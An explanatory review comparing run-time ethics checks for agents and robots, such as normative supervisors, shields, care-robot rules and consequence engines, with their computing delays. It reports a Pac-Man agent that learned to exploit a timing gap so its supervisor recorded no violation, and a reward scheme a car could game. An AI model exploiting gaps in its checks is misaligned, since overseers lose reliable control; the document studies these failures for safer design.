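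The supervisor hurt the agent's performance more in a small maze with one ghost, where Neufeld found that it completely stopped the agent from eating the ghost but reduced wins from 68.5% to 46.6%. Adding penalties for violations during training largely solved this problem.

A further test, in which the blue ghost was the only one Pac-Man was forbidden to eat, exposed a gap in the check. If Pac-Man and the ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the game makes the ghost scared and then lets Pac-Man eat it. The supervisor permitted the move because the ghost was not scared at the time of the check, but that verdict was out of date before the move was complete. When Neufeld had the supervisor filter moves during training as well, an agent in the small maze learned to cause this situation, because it still received the points and the supervisor recorded no violation.

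### How long each check takes

On a laptop with a four-core 1.6 GHz processor, SPINdle took 1.1 ms on average to derive its conclusions in the vegan games, and 97 ms at most. The search for the least bad move, which the agent rarely needed, took 45.6 ms on average and between 15 and 114 ms. Neufeld and colleagues give no percentiles, so it is unclear how often a check came close to the maximum. The 1.1 ms covers only the prover's reasoning, not the time needed to translate the game state and pass data between the game and the supervisor.

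The paper gives no times for whole games, but the scores allow a rough estimate. A win without eating ghosts earns 1,470 points minus one for each move, so a score of 1,270 means 200 moves. At 1.1 ms per move, the prover would need about 0.22 seconds for the whole game.

That delay would be acceptable in most games, and Pac-Man moves in turns, so the game pauses while the supervisor runs. The hypothetical robot arm from earlier had 7 ms to spare in each 20 ms cycle. The average check would fit, the slowest would overrun by several cycles, and even the fastest search for a least bad move would take twice the time available. That search runs only when every option breaks a norm, which may be when a physical robot can least tolerate a delay.

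### Why linear inference can still be slow

In this logic, one run of the prover takes time proportional to the size of the theory (the number of rules plus the number of statements in them). This is unusually fast for a logic that can handle exceptions and conflicts, but richer moral theories can take far longer.

The total delay still depends on how often the prover has to run. With *n* possible actions, the supervisor's original version needs one run per step if some action is permitted, and 1 + *n* if none is. The action-by-action version needs *n* runs at every step. Pac-Man has five moves, so either version needs at most six runs per step. A robot with 50 possible actions that makes 20 decisions a second would need 1,000 runs a second with the action-by-action version, so each run could take at most 1 ms, even if the processor did nothing else.

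The theory also grows with the number of actions. An agent can do only one thing at a time, so Neufeld's translator can add a rule for every ordered pair of actions, such as "going north counts as not going east". That makes *n*(*n* − 1) rules, or 20 for five actions and 2,450 for fifty. If the prover runs once per action, going from five actions to fifty multiplies the work caused by these rules alone by about 1,200. A robot arm with continuous commands has no finite list of actions to check unless its designers divide the commands into steps.

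Another drawback is that the logic has no variables, so "any ghost next to any cell" has to become a separate rule for each combination of cells. Neufeld and colleagues avoided most of this by generating only the rules that apply in the current state, so the theory rarely contained more than 50. A street full of people and vehicles would need many more.

Neufeld and colleagues describe the added computation as "not prohibitive" but "substantive". They expect the method to work best where transparency matters more than speed. Designers can save time by computing the permitted actions before deployment, but they may have to recompute them if the norms change.

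### "If, then, unless" rules for a care robot

In SLEEC@run.time, De Sanctis and colleagues run social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules as an *abstract state machine*. The machine's state is a collection of named values, and its rules have the form "if this condition holds, change these values". At each step, all rules whose conditions hold take effect together. Some values are inputs, such as whether the patient is exercising, and others are outputs, one for each action the rules may oblige the robot to take.

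One rule covers the breaks in a training session:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen how to continue.
- Unless the patient has physical problems from the exercises, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

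Suppose a patient stops after six of ten repetitions, the robot has already given encouragement, and the patient is not in pain. The first three conditions hold and the fourth does not, so the machine selects the question on the screen.

The order of the exceptions can lead to odd results. If a patient finishes all ten repetitions and then has a sharp pain in the knee, the second condition is false, so the machine goes no further down the list and the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session when the patient merely lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software. In defeasible deontic logic, a designer could instead rank a rule about pain above all the others, so that it applied whether or not the patient had finished.

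The rules sit inside a loop with four stages, a common design for software that adapts itself while running:

1. *Monitor*: a program turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. *Analyse*: when a condition changes, a component called the Enforcer has the state machine carry out one step, which determines whether any rule applies.
3. *Plan*: the same step produces the list of obligations.
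4. *Execute*: another program translates each obligation, such as "alert the nurse", into tasks. The robot carries these out in place of what it had planned.

All four stages share a store of knowledge about the robot and its surroundings. De Sanctis and colleagues' system can also load revised rules while the robot is running.

The Normative Supervisor filters the agent's possible moves before the policy chooses one, whereas SLEEC@run.time reacts to changes in the situation. The robot keeps working while SLEEC@run.time runs its check, so it may continue doing something the rules no longer allow until the new obligation arrives.

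### 750 test cases and a 76 ms delay

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases by giving random values to the conditions in the nine rules. For each case, they worked out in advance which obligations should follow from the rules' definitions. The system produced the expected result every time.

This is good evidence that the software applies the rules as written, but not that the rules themselves are good. To assess the rules, the team interviewed four academics in computing-related fields who had all published on SLEEC methods. The experts found the rules generally correct and suggested several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about whether refusing to share data without consent serves the patient's autonomy or only meets a legal requirement. The team did not interview nurses or patients.

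The team measured the delay from the moment a simulated condition changed to the moment the robot received its instruction:

| Part of the system | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model | 1.68 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms |
| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms |
| Whole system | 76.1 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms |

The rules account for about 2% of the average delay. Most of the rest comes from passing messages between separate programs. The Enforcer is also written in Python, which is slower than the Java used for the rule model. The wireless network adds little, with an average round trip of 3.4 ms. A more compact design could probably remove much of the delay without changing the rules.

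The Enforcer's maximum is higher than the whole system's because the bottom row excludes the many checks that end without an obligation and so send no instruction to the robot. Most of the slow checks came in the first few steps after a start, probably while the Java program was warming up. An operator could run some dummy checks before the robot begins work.

### Is the overhead negligible?

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible, which seems fair for the care robot. Its rules include a one-minute rest between exercises and a five-minute limit for waking a patient, so a 76 ms delay hardly matters. The delay would matter more in spoken conversation, where it is over a third of the usual 200 ms gap between speakers. A controller that updates 50 times a second would run almost four cycles before the instruction arrived, and one that updates 200 times a second would run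 15. The rule model alone takes 8 ms at the 99th percentile, so it can't reliably finish within a 5 ms cycle.

The test conditions also limit the claim. A program on a small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot 4, supplied the simulated conditions and received the instructions, while the Enforcer and the rule model ran on a Dell workstation. De Sanctis and colleagues call this a worst case because the robot's computer is weak, but the workstation, which has a much more powerful processor, did most of the computation. Running everything on the robot would be a harder test.

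The measured time also leaves out sensing and the robot's response. A robot has to reach a stable state before it can safely switch tasks. If it is carrying a tray, for example, it may need to put the tray down first, which could take much longer than 76 ms. The team connected the system to a humanoid robot called ARI and demonstrated the exercise rule on it, but this prototype does not yet implement time conditions such as the one-minute rest.

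The paper also reports an average overhead of 0.113 ms for 250 test cases on a laptop. That is less than a tenth of the time the rule model alone took on the workstation, even though the laptop ran all the components. The figure may actually be in seconds, which would make it 113 ms, so it is too uncertain to support any conclusion. "Overhead" in the paper means elapsed time, so the results do not measure how much processing power the module uses.

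### Larger sets of rules

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets to see how the delay grows. Each set had 10 to 60 rules, and each rule had 2 to 20 clauses, where a clause is either the basic rule or one of its exceptions. They ran 50 test cases on each set, 5,500 in all.

The rule model's running time grew roughly as the number of clauses to the power of 2.07, so doubling the clauses multiplies the time by about 4.2. Because the delay from the other components barely changed, the rule model becomes the main source of delay once there are enough clauses.

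The rule model is still fast at realistic sizes. It took 3 ms on average for a set about as large as the care robot's, slightly more than in the main experiment because the slow first steps had more weight in a shorter test. It took 15 ms for a set comparable to Autocar, a published example with 39 rules, and about 300 ms for around 300 clauses. The largest sets, with 1,200 clauses, would take about five seconds if the fitted exponent holds.

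De Sanctis and colleagues consider such large sets unlikely in practice. But they also suggest that the robot could offer services in other domains, with additional rules for each, and that rules could adapt to individual users. Both would increase the number of clauses.

One remedy might be to load only the rules that apply to the current situation. The care robot's rules already have scopes such as "mealtime" and "training time", but the model treats a scope as one more condition and goes through all the rules at every step. If 1,200 clauses were split into ten separate scopes of 120, the same growth curve suggests each check would take about 45 ms instead of five seconds. Neufeld and colleagues save time similarly by generating rules only for Pac-Man's current position.

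### Where the facts come from

In both sets of experiments, the engine received its facts ready-made. The game supplied the exact positions of the ghosts, and the test program supplied conditions such as "the patient is distressed". A robot in a rehabilitation centre would have to work these out from cameras, microphones and a smartwatch, which takes time that neither group measured. As with Arkin's ethical governor, the rules cannot correct a mistaken description of the scene.

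Before a rule engine could apply the norm on medical data to a language model's output, it would also need to be given the relevant facts, such as whether the patient had consented. Determining this from the conversation would probably require another language model or a trained classifier, which could easily take longer than the 1 or 2 ms that these engines spend on the rules.

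## Working out permitted actions before deployment

A theorem prover gives the same verdict every time it receives the same facts, norms and proposed action. Designers can therefore run it on every combination before deployment, store the verdicts, and let the robot look them up. This may take more computation in total, because many combinations will never arise, but the reasoning doesn't delay the robot's actions.

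### A lookup table instead of a prover

In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) builds such a table and calls it a *normative filter*. A program lists every combination of the yes-or-no facts that the norms mention. For each combination, it runs the action-by-action version of the supervisor once and stores how many norms each action would break.

At run time, the current facts determine which row of the table applies, and the agent may choose only among the actions with the lowest count in that row. The stored count is the same one the prover would have produced, so using the table speeds up the verdict without changing it.

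Neufeld tested the filter on the merchant who crosses a forest with bandits. The norms depend on whether the merchant is in a dangerous area and whether bandits are attacking, which makes four combinations for each action. When both are true, fighting breaks the ban on dangerous areas and the duty to negotiate, whereas unloading the goods breaks only the ban. The table therefore holds a 2 for fighting and a 1 for unloading, so the merchant has to unload.

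Building the table took 484 ms. Neufeld then used it to train the agent, which needs a verdict at every step of every practice game. Training over 3,000 games took 21 ms with the table and 4,542 ms with the prover. The table cut training time by about 99.54% for every number of games tested. These results are for training in a small game, and the paper doesn't report how long a single lookup takes on a running system.

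The absolute times are also doubtful. If they are correct, a whole game with the prover took 1.5 ms, but one run of the same prover averaged 1.1 ms in Pac-Man, and each game has many steps. If the training times are really in seconds, the percentage stays the same, but the time spent building the table is recovered within the first game instead of after about 330 games.

### How quickly the table grows

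With *k* relevant facts and *n* actions, the table has 2^*k* × *n* entries, and each requires a run of the prover. For five actions, at an assumed 1 ms per run, the cost is:

| Relevant facts | Prover runs | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,120 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 5,242,880 | 87 minutes |
| 30 | 5.4 billion | 62 days |

The filter already ignores facts that no norm mentions. Neufeld suggests also leaving out combinations of facts that cannot occur. Suppose ten of the twenty facts are about which of ten rooms a robot is in. Exactly one of them is true at any time, so those ten facts have 10 possible combinations instead of 1,024. This cuts the number of prover runs from 5.2 million to 51,200, which take less than a minute.

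When the norms change, the operator has to build a new table. With ten facts this takes seconds, and the robot can keep using the old table in the meantime. With twenty facts, the robot might follow outdated norms for an hour and a half. A new norm that mentions one new fact also doubles the size of the table.

The filter also stores less information than the prover produces. The table shows that fighting breaks two norms, but it doesn't show which two unless the designers also store the norms' names.

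Like the supervisor, the table looks only one step ahead. The logic behind it also cannot express duties that extend over time, such as meeting a deadline. Shields can handle both problems if the designers have a model of how the environment behaves.

### Shields and planning ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning agents. The method needs a simplified model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level always stays below 100.

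One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent learns how to operate the valve so that the heater uses little energy. The shield for the tank is computed in three steps:

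1. The program combines the model and the specification into a game. The environment chooses how the water level changes within the limits of the model, and the agent chooses what to do with the valve. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
2. It finds the *winning region*, which is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. To do so, it starts with all states that break no rule and removes any state from which the environment can force the game out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
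3. For each state in the winning region, it lists the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the region. These lists are the table of permitted actions.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at two litres a second could fill it to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, because three could drain before the valve may open again. A check of the present level alone would allow the valve to open at 95 litres.

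A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. Replacement also works with a policy already trained without a shield. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields on a desktop computer. The shields for a robot in a 9 × 9 grid and a simulated car driving around a block took 2 seconds each, and the shield for the tank took less than a second. The shielded car never crashed during training, whereas an unshielded car was still crashing at the end.

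The same method can enforce a moral norm if designers can state it as something that must never happen, such as a care robot entering an occupied bathroom. It is less suitable for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been violated.

The guarantee also depends on the model. If the environment does something the model rules out, this counts as a win for the agent in the game, and from then on the shield permits every action. So if a tank leaks unexpectedly, the shield could stop protecting it.

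### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely, which can leave an agent with few permitted actions. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery drone whose policy ignored safety and had a 24% chance of ending in a bad state, such as a crash. A classical shield reduced that chance to zero but permitted only 21% of the policy's choices.

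Designers can instead set a limit on the probability of a violation. A common shortcut is to judge each step separately and block an action if it increases the risk too much. This doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit, because small risks can add up over many steps. In several tests by Heck and colleagues, a shield of this kind blocked nothing, even though the policy exceeded the limit.

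They also prove that no shield can keep every policy within such a limit without ever interfering with an acceptable one. Suppose a delivery robot is sent at random, with equal probability, into a left or a right corridor. Each corridor has a slow route and a shortcut that is certain to break a norm, and the limit on violations is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always breaks the norm. When the robot proposes the shortcut on the left, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right, so it must either block an acceptable policy or let an unacceptable one through.

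Heck and colleagues therefore accept some unnecessary blocking. One of their shields uses logs of the agent's earlier choices to decide which risky choices it can permit together. Another starts out strict and permits more after each run of the task. With a 20% risk limit, the log-based shield permitted 66% of the drone's choices and the gradually extended one permitted 54%. Both kept the risk within the limit. The second shield has to wait until a run ends because updating the permissions during the run can break the guarantee.

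*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents *TempestPy*, a tool that computes the risk of every action in every state in advance and permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky actions so that the agent can keep acting, but their risk may be far above the threshold.

### Measured speed

Heck and colleagues measured how many checks their shields completed on a single processor core. The figures include the simulator's time for each step, so the checks alone were faster.

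| Shield | Checks per second | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,200–2,900 | 1–11 MB |
| Built from logs | 1,600–2,300 | 40–391 MB |
| Extended after each run | 700–1,800 | 72–432 MB |

Even the slowest result works out at about 1.4 ms per check, which would fit within the hypothetical robot arm's 7 ms of spare time. These are averages, however, and the paper gives no percentiles. The largest model had 87,000 states. All the shields also needed less than a second of computation in advance.

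The delay returns if the system has to analyse its model at every step. *RECREG* (2026) measured this in a small version of Pac-Man. Modes without such analysis ran at about 2,600 steps a second. An exact analysis at each step cut the speed to about 250 steps a second, or 4 ms per step, and a statistical estimate based on 10,000 samples cut it to 27, or 37 ms per step. In the simplest environment, the exact analysis only halved the speed, so the slowdown depends heavily on the size of the model.

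### Larger environments

The time to solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. A grid with 100 cells has 100 possible positions for one robot and a million for three.

To save time, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into smaller ones that share information and computes their shields in parallel. Another approach is to discard hopeless states early. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) computes shields that also steer an agent away from high speeds and sharp turns. Two optimised methods were much faster than the basic one, and the method that discards states before each round was the fastest when there were many to discard.

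*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that avoids computing the whole table. Many agents do not make a real decision at every step. A service robot that enters a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end, so its computer can use that time to analyse the options there. Other agents may move in the meantime, so the analysis has to cover all the positions they could reach. If one of them commits to a route early, the computer can update the result.

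One test of the shield used a two-player version of Snake, in which a snake chooses a direction at each crossing. For each direction, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a set number of steps, called the *horizon*. It then blocks directions that are much riskier than the safest one, which always remains available even if it is dangerous.

With a horizon of up to 17 steps, all 200 computations timed at each setting finished within a second. With 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds. An earlier team had needed about six hours to compute a complete shield in advance for a similar game, with a horizon of only ten steps.

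The analysis adds no delay if it finishes before the snake reaches the crossing. But Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long it can take, and they recommend the method only for agents that can safely wait. A factory robot whose tasks take minutes may be able to stop at a junction for a few seconds, but a car in moving traffic cannot. A system that makes a new decision every 20 ms would have almost no time for the analysis between decisions.

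### Shields for delayed observations

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) includes the longest possible delay in the game to keep the shield's verdicts from going out of date. For each combination of the last observed state and the actions the agent has chosen since then, the shield permits only actions that are safe whatever else has happened in the meantime.

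The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with its standard driver made more reckless. In one test, the car approached a crosswalk while a pedestrian could move up to a metre in each half-second step. With a longer delay, the pedestrian might have moved further since the last observation, so the shield made the car brake earlier. The car never broke the safety rule, but it occasionally reached a state in which the shield had no permitted action, because the model rounds off positions and speeds.

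A second test measured how much the caution costs. A robot collected treasures in a small grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. The table shows the time to compute the pedestrian shield, and the robot's results in the grid over 2,000 steps:

| Delay in steps | Time to compute pedestrian shield | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 s | 42.5 | 90.9 |
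| 1 | 9 s | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 34 s | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 119 s | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The robot collected 37% fewer treasures with a three-step delay than with no delay, so a slow ethics check reduces performance even when the shield correctly accounts for the delay.

The method counts delay in whole steps. Each step in the driving model lasts half a second, so a 40 ms check would count as a half-second delay. Designers could use shorter steps, but a long delay would then cover many of them, and in the pedestrian test each step of delay after the first multiplied the computing time by about 3.5 to 4.

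### Training the norms into the policy

Designers can also use the prover during training and leave it out of the finished system. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, calls this *norm-guided reinforcement learning*. The prover checks each action the agent tries, and the agent receives a penalty if the norms forbid it. In one version, the agent learns separate estimates of future penalties and future rewards. It selects the actions with the smallest expected penalty and uses the rewards only to choose among those. The size of the penalty then doesn't affect which policies are most compliant, because doubling every penalty leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

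An agent trained in this way can plan around a norm. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route includes a private road it is not allowed to use. A module that checks each step turns the car back at the entrance, while a car that has learned the norm takes another route from the start. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, the module must choose between two violations that better planning would have avoided.

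The original method gave an action the same penalty whether it broke one norm or two. When bandits attacked the merchant in a dangerous area it could not avoid, fighting and unloading its goods carried the same penalty, and the merchant fought because fighting had a higher expected reward. Neufeld solved this with *violation counting*, which led the merchant to unload its goods instead. The agent still starts with the actions that have the smallest expected penalty, but it then keeps only those that break the fewest norms in the current state and takes the one with the highest expected reward.

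In another map, the merchant could avoid one dangerous area only by taking a detour through two others. The trained agent deliberately entered the first area, which reduced the total number of violations. A filter that minimises violations at each step would have sent it on the detour.

Neufeld proves that the best policy under this method minimises the expected number of non-compliant steps, with later steps counting for less. A step that breaks five norms counts the same as a step that breaks one, and the method uses the number of violations only to choose between actions with equal expected penalties. The agent could therefore prefer a single very bad act to two minor ones.

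*Restraining bolts* also work through training. The original version gives the agent an extra reward whenever it satisfies a rule written in temporal logic. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), the researchers' own account, explains why this can fail for conditional norms. The rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is logically satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians, so a car could collect rewards by driving around empty streets instead of going to its destination.

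*Normative restraining bolts* punish violations instead. They can represent exceptions, and duties that arise after a violation, but designers have to find suitable penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent when the norms change. The latest version, the *ordered normative restraining bolt*, treats norms as separate objectives and ranks them. An algorithm then computes penalties large enough for higher-ranked norms to take priority. In a test, the agent had to reach a market by a deadline and stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. It entered a dangerous area once, because it could not reach the market otherwise, and then did not enter another, although doing so would have been profitable. Designers can also switch individual norms on and off.

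*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trains an agent under obligations written in a logic designed for uncertain outcomes, but does not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

### What is lost without a separate check

A policy with norms trained into it adds no delay or compute at run time, but it has no separate component to stop a bad action. The mathematical guarantees apply to an agent that has learned the best possible policy, which a real agent may not have done. The ordered bolts can switch off a known norm, but adding a norm left out of training would presumably require more training.

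Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an agent stays safe when designers remove the shield it trained with. In most of the Snake experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one. A shield that blocks every dangerous action also prevents the agent from learning that the action is dangerous. Adding penalties for blocked actions did not solve the problem. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found that agents stayed safe without the shield in tasks where they could observe only part of their surroundings. A designer cannot assume either result for a new task, so it is safer to leave the shield in place, and a lookup adds very little delay.

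Neufeld proposes a reporting module for systems that run without the prover. The agent keeps the violation counts from training. When it chooses an action with a count above zero, the module runs the prover for that state alone, checks all the available actions and records which would have broken the fewest norms. Since a well-trained agent should rarely commit violations, the prover would rarely run.

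This restores some transparency but does not prevent violations. The report shows which norms the action broke and the alternatives, but not why the agent learned to choose that action. The trigger also depends on the stored counts. If an operator adds a norm after training without updating the counts, an action that breaks only the new norm still has a count of zero, so the module does not run the prover.

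The normative filter can supply the missing check with little delay. An operator can train the policy to account for the norms when planning and still look up each proposed action in a table outside the policy. In the small Pac-Man maze, combining this kind of training with external checks also led to fewer situations with no permitted move. Those checks used the prover, but the filter would give the same results without it.

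## Predicting harm by simulation or with a learned moral classifier

A rule engine requires someone to specify in advance which acts count as violations. That works for eating a ghost or sharing medical data, but a robot in a busy corridor can cause harm in more ways than anyone could list. An ethics module can instead simulate the consequences of each action, or use a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise actions people consider wrong. Simulation usually takes much longer than a rule check, and the classifiers tested so far make many mistakes.

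### Simulating each action before the robot takes it

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory calls its simulation module a *consequence engine*. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, then scores the danger in the outcome. *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Winfield, 2014) describes the engine as a governor, like Arkin's. It rules out bad actions and leaves the rest to the robot's ordinary controller.

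Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, give the example of a robot near a person who is about to walk into a hole. The engine rates the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine forwards the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it forwards the actions that are least dangerous for the person. In this example, the least dangerous action is "ahead right", which makes the robot bump into the person before they reach the hole. A rule against touching people would have forbidden the only action that helps, unless its author had foreseen this situation and added an exception.

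The group tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, with a second e-puck in the role of the person. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square. When the first robot was alone, it always avoided the hole on the way to its goal. When the second robot drove towards the hole, the first one intercepted it every time. In these trials, the engine ruled out actions and, once it predicted danger, also gave higher scores to moves towards the endangered robot, which made the rescue faster.

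The group then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the first robot rescued at least one in about 58% and both in 9%. In the other runs, it tried to save both and reached neither. The engine recalculated from scratch every half second, so nothing committed the robot to one rescue. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise, because small differences in position or timing sometimes made one robot appear to be in danger first.

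*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) presents a similar module built for small humanoid NAO robots. The module enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best, which prevents the robot from switching back and forth over tiny differences. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test it with two people in danger.

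### The cost of looking ahead

The computing time depends on how many actions the engine simulates, how far ahead, and how fast the simulator runs. If it simulates *A* actions for *H* seconds each, in steps of δ seconds that each take *c* seconds to compute, one round takes

T = A × (H/δ) × c.

In each round of the e-puck trials, the engine simulated about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. The simulated robots updated ten times a second, so each prediction had 100 steps and each round had about 3,000. The simulator, a two-dimensional program called Stage, ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time, or 0.17 ms per step, so a round took about half a second.

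The robot's own controller continued to update ten times a second, so the engine did not slow the robot's movements. But it did delay the robot's response to new dangers, because it passes on its scores only after simulating every action. If a danger appears just after a round starts, the robot has to wait until the end of the next round, which can be up to a second later. In that time an e-puck at full speed covers 10 cm, but a person can walk 1.4 metres.

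To react faster, the engine has to simulate less in each round. At 20 rounds a second, the same simulator could check three actions per round, looking ten seconds ahead, or 30 actions, looking one second ahead. The hypothetical robot arm with 7 ms to spare could check four actions one second ahead. A real arm that grips objects would also need a simulator more detailed than Stage, and the added detail would probably make it slower.

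Explicit checks are much faster. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a module that compares a robot's proposed action with written policies. In a software simulation, the check took less than 0.72 microseconds at the 99th percentile. On a real robot, passing each message between programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds, but even 500 microseconds is about a thousandth of the half second the consequence engine takes.

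Several computers can share the simulations, because no prediction depends on another. With 30 machines, one for each action, a round would take about 17 ms plus the time to send the results. The delay would be much shorter, but the total computation would be the same.

More computers help little if the engine has to consider sequences of actions. Winfield's engine assumes that the robot keeps to the same action for the full ten seconds. If the robot could switch once, 30 actions would give 900 sequences, and simulating all of them in full would take 15 seconds. If it could switch twice, simulating all the sequences would take seven and a half minutes.

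A longer horizon has drawbacks even with unlimited computing power. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) notes that prediction errors grow with time, and that almost every action leads to some danger if the engine simulates far enough ahead. A robot that avoided every such action would stop moving.

That study tested an e-puck that had to cross a corridor while five others moved around in it. To save computation, the engine ignored goals and robots outside an area around the e-puck. It also varied how far ahead it simulated, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe prediction, it lengthened this horizon by 50% for the next round. After a dangerous one, it shortened the horizon by 20% and reran the simulation immediately. With these shortcuts, it needed only about nine simulations per round.

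The study compared this robot with one that relied on its proximity sensors, in 54 pairs of runs. The share of time that another robot was within 22 cm fell from 25.2% to 2.0%. The journey took 31.6 seconds instead of 19.6, mostly because the engine made the robot take detours, which added far more time than the engine's calculations.

Vanderelst and Winfield reduced the computation further. Their module evaluates at most five destinations: two fixed goals and three points along the other robot's expected path. It drops any point the robot could not reach in time and assumes that both robots walk in straight lines. They argue that people also weigh only two or three options at once, and that a short list should prevent delays. The module ran about once a second, but they do not report how long each round took to compute. The NAO robots walked at no more than 8 cm a second, so the tests do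 not show whether the module could respond quickly enough to a person.

### What a simulator can judge

A consequence engine can detect a danger that no rule mentions, as long as the simulator can represent it. It can also predict further ahead than Neufeld's supervisor, which checked only Pac-Man's next move.

The engine still needs some written norms, because its designers have to decide how to weigh the outcomes. Vanderelst and Winfield used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. Their module rates the human's predicted safety from 0 to 1. The score depends only on that rating when it is 0.75 or below, and otherwise combines the robot's own safety with whether it is following its orders. In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous spot, went there when ordered to, blocked the other robot's path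 to danger, and did so again despite an order to go elsewhere.

Adding up such scores assumes that obedience and safety can be measured on the same scale. Ghasemi and Crowley object that moral considerations usually have no common scale, so the result depends on the numbers the designer chooses. A rule engine can avoid this by ranking its rules.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a version of the engine written for a model checker, a program that can examine every possible run of a system. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this version compares outcomes using logic instead of numbers, by how severe they are and whether they happen to a human or a robot. A model checker can then confirm that the engine always ranks the right outcome highest, but not that the simulator predicted the outcome correctly.

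The predictions in these experiments were unusually easy. Cameras around the arena gave the engine almost exact positions, and in the e-puck trials it also had a copy of the program that drove the other robots. Real pedestrians would be harder to predict because they change their minds and a robot would have to locate them with its own sensors.

In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that a robot that judges consequences is much easier to build than one that follows duties, because a simulation can estimate consequences. This is true of collisions and falls. But a simulator of moving bodies can't help with a norm against sharing a patient's data without consent, because the robot's movements don't show whether the patient has agreed. The care robot's rule engine applies that norm in a few milliseconds once it has the facts.

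### An artificial conscience for text games

A classifier can judge wrongs that have nothing to do with physical movement, such as lying or theft, if the action is described in words. Researchers have tested these classifiers mainly in text adventures, where the player reads a description of a scene and types or selects an action.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 adventure games from the 1980s company Infocom. Annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling morally relevant events by three degrees of severity. The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

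The agent in this study has two parts. A language model proposes actions, and a reinforcement learning component estimates the value *Q* of each. The researchers added what they call an artificial conscience, a classifier that receives a short sentence such as "I take the wallet." and returns a score *f* for how immoral the action is. They had trained it on ETHICS, a collection of everyday situations with moral labels. The adjusted value is

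Q′ = Q − 10 if f is above a threshold, and Q′ = Q otherwise.

Suppose the agent values stealing a wallet at 6 and walking on at 2. If the classifier flags stealing, a penalty of 10 lowers the theft's value to −4, and the agent walks on. In these games, a penalty that large works almost as a ban.

The conscience lowered the average immorality score per game from 3.13 to 1.90, a fall of 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its table.) The average share of remaining points that the agents earned hardly changed, falling from 3.68% to 3.64%. Both shares are low, even though the agents started from five different positions in each game, so the study does not show how a conscience would affect the performance of an agent that plays well.

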